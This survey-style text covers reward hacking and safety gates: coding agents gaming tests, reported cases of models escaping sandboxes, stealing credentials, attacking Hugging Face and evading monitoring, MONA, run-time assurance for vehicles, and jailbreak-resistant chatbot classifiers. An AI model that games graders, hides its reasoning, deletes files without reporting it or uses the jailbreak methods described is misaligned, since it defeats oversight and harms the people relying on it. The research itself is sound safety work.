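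A harmless case from OpenAI shows how a judge's quirk spreads. OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI (Rogero, 2026). The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures, so the models trained on it began to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up with the habit.

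### Why an accurate judge can be a poor teacher

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always the best one. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time and a poor one otherwise. One judge scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the answers correctly, but the good answer is 0.005 above the average score with the first judge and 0.5 above it with the second, so training with the second judge pushes the model toward the good answer 100 times as hard.

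Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance between a score and the mean score, over the answers the model is likely to give. They prove that the time needed to raise true quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

*V*^(−1/3)

where *V* is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

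Their second theorem shows that, for any starting model, there is a perfectly accurate judge with which improvement takes arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate judge with which it is fast. The accurate judge puts all the likely answers in the right order but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate one scores a single good answer far above all others, so training makes that answer common even though the judge ranks the rest wrongly. The proof uses a simplified model with a separate adjustable weight for every possible answer.

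To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several judges and used a stronger reward model's scores as the true quality. One judge ranked answers exactly as the stronger model did, but its scores were squeezed together, with a variance of 0.11. The other judges correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own answers, but their scores had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. True quality rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate judge than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training with one imperfect judge worked better than training directly on the true quality.

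These results are about the speed of training, but the judge's accuracy still matters. In longer runs with the imperfect judges, true quality stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. A developer with time to train longer would want the more accurate judge.

The theory also makes it harder to treat the judge as a separate, interchangeable part. The variance depends on which answers the model tends to give, so training with the same judge can improve one model quickly and another slowly. Razin and colleagues prove this too, and observed it when they trained several language models with four public reward models. Testing the judge alone therefore can't show how well it will train a particular proposer.

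### Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

A coding agent receives a task, such as fixing a bug, then edits files and runs commands until it decides it has finished. In a typical setup, automatic tests run the program, and the agent receives a reward if they pass. The tests need little computation, and their results don't depend on how elegant the code looks. But they cover only some of the possible inputs, and the agent often works on the same computer where they are stored.

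In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) set up programming problems where cheating was easy. An agent could, for example, write a program that returned stored answers for the test inputs, or edit the test files. They compared three ways of catching this: extra tests the agent never saw, a check for edited test files, and a language model that looked for cheating. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little.

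Asking agents not to cheat does not reliably help. Rogero reproduces 2025 results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found reward hacking in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and 95% when it included a request for methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in all. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% cheated. A gate can therefore block a bad candidate without stopping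 it from spreading, if other agents can read what was blocked.

Training makes the problem worse when cheating succeeds. Rogero cites a joint study of OpenAI's o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The study found that when a user's instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded, o3 favored the grader, and did so more strongly as training went on.

In a more serious case in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system during training for over two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It patched the flaws and continued training, and within days the models had found another way in. They then reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to a test. In Rogero's reading, OpenAI had been reinforcing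 this behavior for as long as it kept succeeding.

### What else reward hacking teaches

Anthropic wanted to know whether a model that learns to cheat, for example on programming tests, also behaves differently elsewhere. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models in 80 environments from the company's real training runs, all of which they knew to be open to reward hacking. They regard this as a plausible stand-in for training by a developer that had made little effort to prevent cheating.

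The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in training. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation it attacked Hugging Face after confirming that the site appeared to be real. It also tampered with its own reward, gave dangerous biological advice when a grader seemed likely to reward it, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The model it was trained from never carried out an unauthorized attack.

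In its written reasoning, Hacker-Opus showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. The model appeared aligned when a test had no obvious grader or when misbehaving would not score well. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation, research sabotage, or interest in reward beyond the current task. They conclude that the model pursues reward within each task and that ordinary behavioral tests would barely reveal this.

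Comparing Hacker-Opus with its starting point can't fully separate the effect of the hacks from that of so much additional training, so Qi and colleagues describe reward hacking only as a plausible risk factor behind recent cybersecurity incidents. Their result fits an earlier Anthropic study of production training, from November 2025. According to Rogero, that study found that learning to reward hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

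The November study also found a more successful remedy, called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is then following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience along with the cheating. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later work found gaps in it. Anthropic recommends it as one defense among several.

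Repairing the judge is the more direct remedy. Rogero reports general agreement that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces cheating, although more capable models find more ways around them. In September 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehavior, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Developers can also have another model monitor an agent's written reasoning, but Rogero warns that training against such a monitor can teach the agent to hide its reasoning while it continues to cheat.

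### Cheating rates in December 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, gives recent figures for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The rates below for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's report on the same test, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

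| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The test covers more than tampering with a scorer. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

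The low rates at the top show that developers can suppress most cheating on tasks like these. They are weaker evidence about difficult tasks. Rogero cites a benchmark in which some models that behaved well on standard tasks began to cheat on harder versions. A low rate also doesn't guarantee that cheating will stay rare in the next training run. If a model cheated on 0.8% of attempts, every cheat was rewarded, and each round of training doubled the odds of cheating, the model would cheat on about half of its attempts after seven rounds.

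### A grader and a grader of the grader

Neither software tests nor a proof-checking kernel can check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Developers had often trained models by rewarding correct final answers, but faulty reasoning can lead to a correct answer, and many theorems don't have a numerical answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained a language model to judge proofs.

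They started with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and give it a score. Its reward was

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

where *s*′ is the grader's score and *s* is the mathematicians'. A response in the wrong format earned nothing.

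This reward has a loophole, because a grader that correctly scores a bad proof 0 gets full marks even if the faults it lists are imaginary. So Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, again on mathematicians' labels, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that a correct score with invented reasons no longer earned full reward. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, and the grader had been trained to raise them.

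The proof writer came last. It tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found errors, so Shao and colleagues required it to grade each proof it wrote. Its reward was

0.76 · *s* + 0.24 · (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) · *m*

Here *s* is the grader's score for the proof, *s*′ is the writer's own score, and *m* is the meta-verifier's score for the writer's self-assessment. The table shows the reward when *m* is 1.

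| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The writer earns more for admitting that a proof has failed than for presenting it as correct, and more still for a good proof. But a bad proof that both judges accept still earns the full reward, so the formula makes the writer more honest only about faults the judges can find.

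As the writer improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the grader needed new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling by having the grader analyze each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. This process entirely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

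Repeated grading works if the grader sometimes catches the fault. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding it, all 64 analyses will miss it less than one time in a million. If the grader can't recognize the fault at all, 64 analyses are no better than one, and the automatic process labels the proof correct and trains the next grader to approve it. Independent errors are unlikely here, because each round's proof writer starts as a copy of the grader. Unlike AlphaZero's loop, which the rules of Go corrected, this loop got outside correction only from the mathematicians.

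The competition results are more convincing than the in-house ones because mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. For each problem, the trained model generated 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. On the problems it fully solved, its proofs had passed all 64 analyses. When it failed, it could usually identify the real gap in its own argument. The training evidently produced a judge that can distinguish correct proofs from flawed ones on competition problems, even when the proofs are heavily selected for its approval.

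### Rewarding a plan before seeing how it turns out

An agent that takes several actions in a row can use an early one to weaken the judge of a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking when at least two of the steps are necessary for the hack to work. Its remedy, developed at Google DeepMind, changes which rewards an action gets credit for.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and everything that follows:

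*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *γ* is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits the first action only with

*r*₁ + *A*₁

where *A*₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule, but must not base the estimate on what actually happened next. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

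Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Valid tests earn 0.9, whether they are thorough or trivial. The code then earns the fraction of tests it passes, which is 0.4 for the thorough tests and 1.0 for the trivial ones. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training credits thorough tests with 1.3 and trivial ones with 1.9, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with only the initial 0.9, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

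Farquhar and colleagues tried almost exactly this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. The agent given ordinary training learned to write valid but overly simple tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it had never seen. The agent trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

In Farquhar and colleagues' second environment, the agent had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan using only its rewritten version. The synthetic data made nationality a perfect predictor of the rewarded decision. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this agent's performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about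 as well as is possible without using nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

The third environment was a grid where the agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a block going in. An agent trained to look many steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view and push in two blocks for double the reward, while the MONA agent pushed in one. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's estimates noisier, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, which brought it closer to discovering the hack.

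The ban on using outcomes turned out to be essential. In one version of the loan task, the overseer made its estimate by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, and the reward hacking returned. A prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders who noticed a hack would bet on the high reward it earns, and the overseer would then approve the hack without knowing why.

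MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognized the test inputs and returned stored answers. Training can also reward the agent for making its plan look better to the overseer than it is. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. AlphaGo's Move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol, baffled top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. MONA can still do better than imitating people, since an overseer may recognize a good plan without being able to think of it. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, and recommended more monitoring to detect reward hacking.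 OpenAI failed for two months to notice its models exploiting an internal system, which suggests that monitoring is a weaker substitute than the researchers had hoped.

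## Vehicle and aircraft controllers with an independent checker

MONA's overseer has to estimate how much an action will help later. Engineers who build cars and aircraft can often rely on an easier calculation, which is whether the vehicle could still reach safety after carrying out a command. In their version of the design, a complex controller proposes commands and a simple checker allows or blocks them. When the checker blocks a command, a simple backup controller called the fallback takes over.

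### Simplex

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design in a 2001 paper and called it the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove this for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items. A short check then runs through the result once to see whether it is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is correct however bad the fast program is, so even a person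 could do the fast program's job.

Flight commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's checker only tests whether the simple controller could still stabilize the system after the command, so it lets through many poor commands, such as ones that waste fuel.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older laws can handle. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, a simple and reliable core improves reliability more than diversity, which here means building two different complex controllers and hoping that they fail at different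 times.

### The recoverable region and the switching rule

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car ten meters from a wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can't stop it in time.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. In simplified notation, *x* is the current state, *u* is the proposed command, *F*(*x*, *u*) is the predicted state one time step later, and *R* is the recoverable region:

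- if *F*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*, send *u*
- otherwise, send the fallback's command

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a method that lets the checker judge a command without a map of every safe state. The checker simulates the proposed command for one step and the fallback for the steps after that. It allows the command only if every simulated state is within the limits and the last one is a state where the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as a standstill.

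If the system starts in the recoverable region, an accepted command keeps it there, and so does the fallback after a rejected one. The system therefore never leaves the region, whatever commands the controller proposes. As with Lean's kernel, the proposer doesn't have to be trusted. But this argument also assumes that the predictions are right and the fallback works, and engineers can't prove either for a physical vehicle the way they can prove a theorem.

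### A car approaching a stopped truck

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its brakes slow it by 5 m/s², and they take half a second to respond. The distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *b* the braking rate. The checker must reject any plan that leaves less than this.

Suppose the checker runs ten times a second and a stopped truck is 52.5 m ahead. If the controller proposes holding its speed, the car will be 50.5 m from the truck at the next check and will need 50 m to stop, so the checker allows it. If the controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the car will be moving at 20.2 m/s at the next check and will need 50.9 m to stop, but it will be slightly less than 50.5 m from the truck. The checker rejects the command, and the fallback brakes.

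The required distance grows quickly with speed, and also depends heavily on the braking rate the designers assume:

| Speed | Distance needed, braking at 5 m/s² | Distance needed, braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 195 m |

The car can hit the truck even when the checker follows its rule exactly. If the designers assume the car can brake at 5 m/s² but a damp road allows only 4 m/s², a car that starts the procedure 50 m from the truck hits it at about 9 m/s. If the brakes are as good as assumed but take a full second to respond, the car hits the truck at 10 m/s.

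### Doer and checker in automated vehicles

Developers of automated vehicles often call the controller the doer. It may use machine learning to plan the vehicle's path and be too complex to verify. The checker can be conventional software, which engineers know how to build to strict safety standards.

This saves work only if the doer can't interfere with the checker. Developers who find the checker too cautious may let the doer override it, but then a fault in the doer can cause a crash, and they have to verify the doer after all. The same problem arises if the checker steps in only when the doer reports a fault or stops sending a regular signal that it is running. For example, a timer can keep sending that signal after the planning software has failed. To find such gaps, engineers can imagine that the doer knows the whole design and wants to cause an accident, then look for ways it could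 succeed.

### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies the design mainly to drones. Aircraft developers normally have to show before certification that they built every component rigorously enough, which is very difficult for a neural network. The standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative or a supplement. Developers may use a component they can't certify in the usual way if certified components monitor it in flight and can take over from it. The monitored component can also be a human pilot.

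The standard defines two boundaries. If the aircraft crosses the outer one, the run-time assurance system has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the checker switches to the fallback. The space between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, start the fallback and complete the recovery. In the car example, the truck is the outer boundary and the 50 m distance is the threshold.

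ASTM also defines where the whole system can be relied on:

*D*_RTA = *D*_RF ∩ *D*_M

*D*_RF is the set of conditions in which at least one fallback has been shown to work, and *D*_M is the set in which at least one monitor has been shown to detect trouble. The ∩ means that both must hold. For example, a fallback that works in heavy rain doesn't help if the rain keeps the monitor from detecting trouble.

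Designers should also set an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent "chattering", rapid switching between the controller and the fallback. The standard warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. A drone whose fallback repeatedly takes over may be safe but will complete few deliveries.

### A fighter pilot tries to break the limits

US Air Force F-16s already carry a system of this kind. It monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a less abrupt system, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In September 2024, the team flew 14 scenarios over five flights, with a human pilot deliberately trying to break the limits.

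Guardrails mixes the pilot's commands with the fallback's:

command = (1 − *λ*) · pilot's command + *λ* · fallback's command

with *λ* = e^(−*βh*). Here *h* measures how far inside the recoverable region the aircraft is, and *β* sets how quickly the pilot regains control away from the boundary. Deep inside the region *λ* is almost 0. At the boundary *h* is 0 and *λ* is 1, so the fallback has full control. In these tests the fallback was a level 180-degree turn.

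In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. In another, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll toward the edge of a forbidden area, and Guardrails kept the aircraft flying parallel to the edge. During combined tests, Guardrails also had to keep the force on the pilot to at most 4 g, or four times normal gravity. The force briefly exceeded this limit by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft's response to commands was more complicated than the model's.

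Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate. Under ASTM's definition, however, any violation of the outer boundary is a failure, so a product based on Guardrails would need to limit its commands to somewhat below 4 g. The sample of 14 scenarios is also small. Even if they had been chosen at random and had all gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still be almost 20%, at the 95% confidence level. The result is impressive as a demonstration on a real aircraft, but it can't show that failures are rare enough for routine use.

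Guardrails was also overcautious near the altitude floor, activating relatively far from the limit. The aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot pushed against the floor and control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the fallback more control, but wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) argues that mixing commands has another drawback, because a continuous handover is hard to verify. It also argues that Simplex suits systems with little computing power or time. Singletary and colleagues prove that their mixed commands always keep the aircraft in the recoverable region, but only for a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point flying in still air.

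### Shielding a learning agent

An agent may try dangerous actions during reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a checker, called a shield, that works during and after training. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. It should not interfere with safe actions.

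*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute a shield for a delivery drone on a grid, where wind may push it diagonally. The calculation first marks the cells that contain buildings as unsafe. It then marks a cell as dangerous if the wind could push the drone into a building whichever move the drone chose. For instance, a cell is dangerous if the drone can only move north or east and either move could end in a crash. The calculation repeats this step, treating dangerous cells like buildings, until it finds no more. The remaining cells form the "winning region", and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the drone inside it.

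This region is at least as large as the recoverable region of a Simplex system with the same model, because it accounts for every possible response instead of one fixed fallback. If the car in the earlier example could steer around the truck, a shield that modeled steering could let the car come closer than 50 m.

When designers can't rule out every accident, the shield can limit the probability of one, but it has to keep track of the risks the agent has already taken. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, one action carries a 10% risk each time, another carries none, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. The agent can therefore take the risky action only once. A shield that checks at each step only whether the risk from then on could stay within 10% would allow the action all four times, for a total risk of 34%.

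*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) tested shields that received delayed information about another car approaching an intersection in the driving simulator CARLA. The shields prevented collisions in every case, but braked earlier as the delay grew because they had to allow for anything the other car might have done in the meantime.

Shielding can also reduce performance. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit on the lost reward of

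*η*Δ/(1 − *γ*)

where *η* is the largest share of steps on which the shield intervenes, Δ is the most reward one intervention can cost, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. With *η* = 0.01, Δ = 1 and *γ* = 0.99, the limit is 1. An agent that earns 1 per step would otherwise collect 100 in total, so the loss would be at most 1%. However, the proof compares the two actions from the same state at every step. It leaves out lasting effects, such as the long detour after a shield makes a car miss its exit.

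If the shield replaces an action, the training program should credit the reward to the replacement. Otherwise the agent may learn that the unsafe action earns reward and keep proposing it. Even a well-trained agent has no safety guarantee once developers remove the shield.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world, which nobody can do for a real road. An agent can instead learn the model from experience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) did this for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and achieved perfect safety in all of them, but only once the learned models were properly calibrated.

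### What the guarantee depends on

These systems work because engineers can write down the safe region, the checker is much simpler than the controller, and a safe fallback exists. A formula for stopping distance covers every command a car's controller might propose, but no comparable formula exists for a gate on text or software actions. Even in aviation, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) lists specifying the monitor as an open challenge. If the specification leaves out a hazard, the checker will allow commands that lead to it.

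Keeping the checker simple usually means giving it wide safety margins. Suppose the car follows another one at 20 m/s. A very simple checker assumes the car ahead could stop instantly, so it requires a gap of 50 m, the following car's full stopping distance. If the checker assumes the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², that car needs 25 m to stop, so a gap of 25 m is enough. If both cars brake equally hard, 10 m is enough. In heavy traffic, other drivers will keep moving into a 50 m gap, and the checker will keep braking. A less cautious checker has to estimate how hard the car ahead can brake, which makes the checker more complex, and the estimate may be wrong.

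The fallback can fail too. A car can usually stop, but stopping in a fast lane may cause another accident, and an airplane can't stop in midair. Sha requires engineers to verify that the fallback runs on time and that faults in the complex software can't corrupt it. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says engineers would ideally also use formal methods to verify that the whole architecture limits the system to safe behavior.

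Sensors are the hardest part to keep independent. If the controller and the checker use the same camera and it misses a pedestrian, both will treat the road as clear. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million. But if half of each one's misses come from the shared camera, both miss about one obstacle in 20,000, so the checker only halves the risk.

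Separate sensors help, but a checker that interprets its own camera images may need a neural network as complex as the controller's. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the controller interpret the sensor data and submit evidence with each command, such as readings that show a clear lane. The checker then only has to verify the evidence, which is easier than finding it. The readings must still come from sensors that the controller can't alter, and if a sensor misses a pedestrian, its readings will falsely show a clear lane and pass the check.

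## Output classifiers on chatbots

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to make a chemical weapon, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past this training. Many developers therefore add separate models, called classifiers, that judge the conversation and can block the answer. The classifiers learn from examples to recognize dangerous text.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for Constitutional Classifiers, the gate it built to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version.

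### From written rules to a threshold

The developers first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Without examples of harmless chemistry, a classifier could learn to block the whole subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a freely downloadable classifier trained in a similar way, lists journalism, legal discussion and victim support among the uses its rules protect.

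A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category in the rules. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the developers add harmless material. One classifier learns to judge the user's question and another the answer.

The chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the user sees the text as it appears. At each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate goes above a threshold, the system stops the answer. The system can't take back what the user has already read, and in 1.17% of 10,000 attempted jailbreaks it stopped too late. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) mentions an alternative called SentGuard, which holds back each sentence-sized piece until a classifier has checked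 it. This shows users less unchecked text but makes them wait slightly longer.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on refusals of harmless requests.

### What the first version cost

In the first large test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype in search of a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too many refusals for a usable product.

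A retrained version was much more practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simplified model, a person completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If the other 40% are half-detailed, the chance of completing a step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of success is about two in a million, compared with 7.7% for someone using an unguarded model. A classifier that often fails could therefore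 prevent most disasters. But the model assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody can recover from a mistake by asking again, and both assumptions make the classifier look more effective than it is.

The testers also attacked a second judge, an automated grader that awarded points for details matching an unguarded model's answers. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited this grader instead of defeating the classifiers. For instance, some earned points with very long answers that contained little dangerous information. One apparent universal jailbreak was the result of a software bug that let text keep reaching the user after the classifier had flagged it.

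In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. Its safeguards held for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained answers to all eight test questions, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main weakness of the first version was that it judged questions and answers separately, so each classifier could be right about the text it was given and still let a dangerous exchange through. Attackers could split a dangerous request into pieces that each looked harmless, or have the chatbot disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question.

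The new version, published in January 2026, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that judges the answer as the model writes it, along with the preceding conversation. Testers then looked for serious failures, meaning strategies that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 to the new one.

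The rate of serious failures fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally easy to break, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the new design's favor about a quarter of the time. The better reason to expect an improvement is that the new judge has information the old ones lacked.

### A cheap first stage and a probe

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues divided the work into two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small one can afford many false positives because an exchange it flags gets a second check instead of a refusal. If the stages cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per exchange and a share *f* reaches the second, the average cost is

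*c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂

If the first stage uses one-third as much compute as the second and sends on 10% of traffic, the average compute per exchange is 0.43*c*₂, where *c*₂ is the compute for one run of the second stage. That is less than half of what running the larger classifier on everything would use. But the second stage can't catch an attack that the first one misses, so the developers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

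The first stage of the final version is a probe, which needs even less computation. While the chatbot processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The chatbot has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

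Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges start harmlessly. The training method therefore gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores highest for harm, so the probe isn't penalized for giving a harmless opening a low score. The method also averages scores over 16 tokens, which prevents one odd word from triggering the gate.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then decides using

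0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

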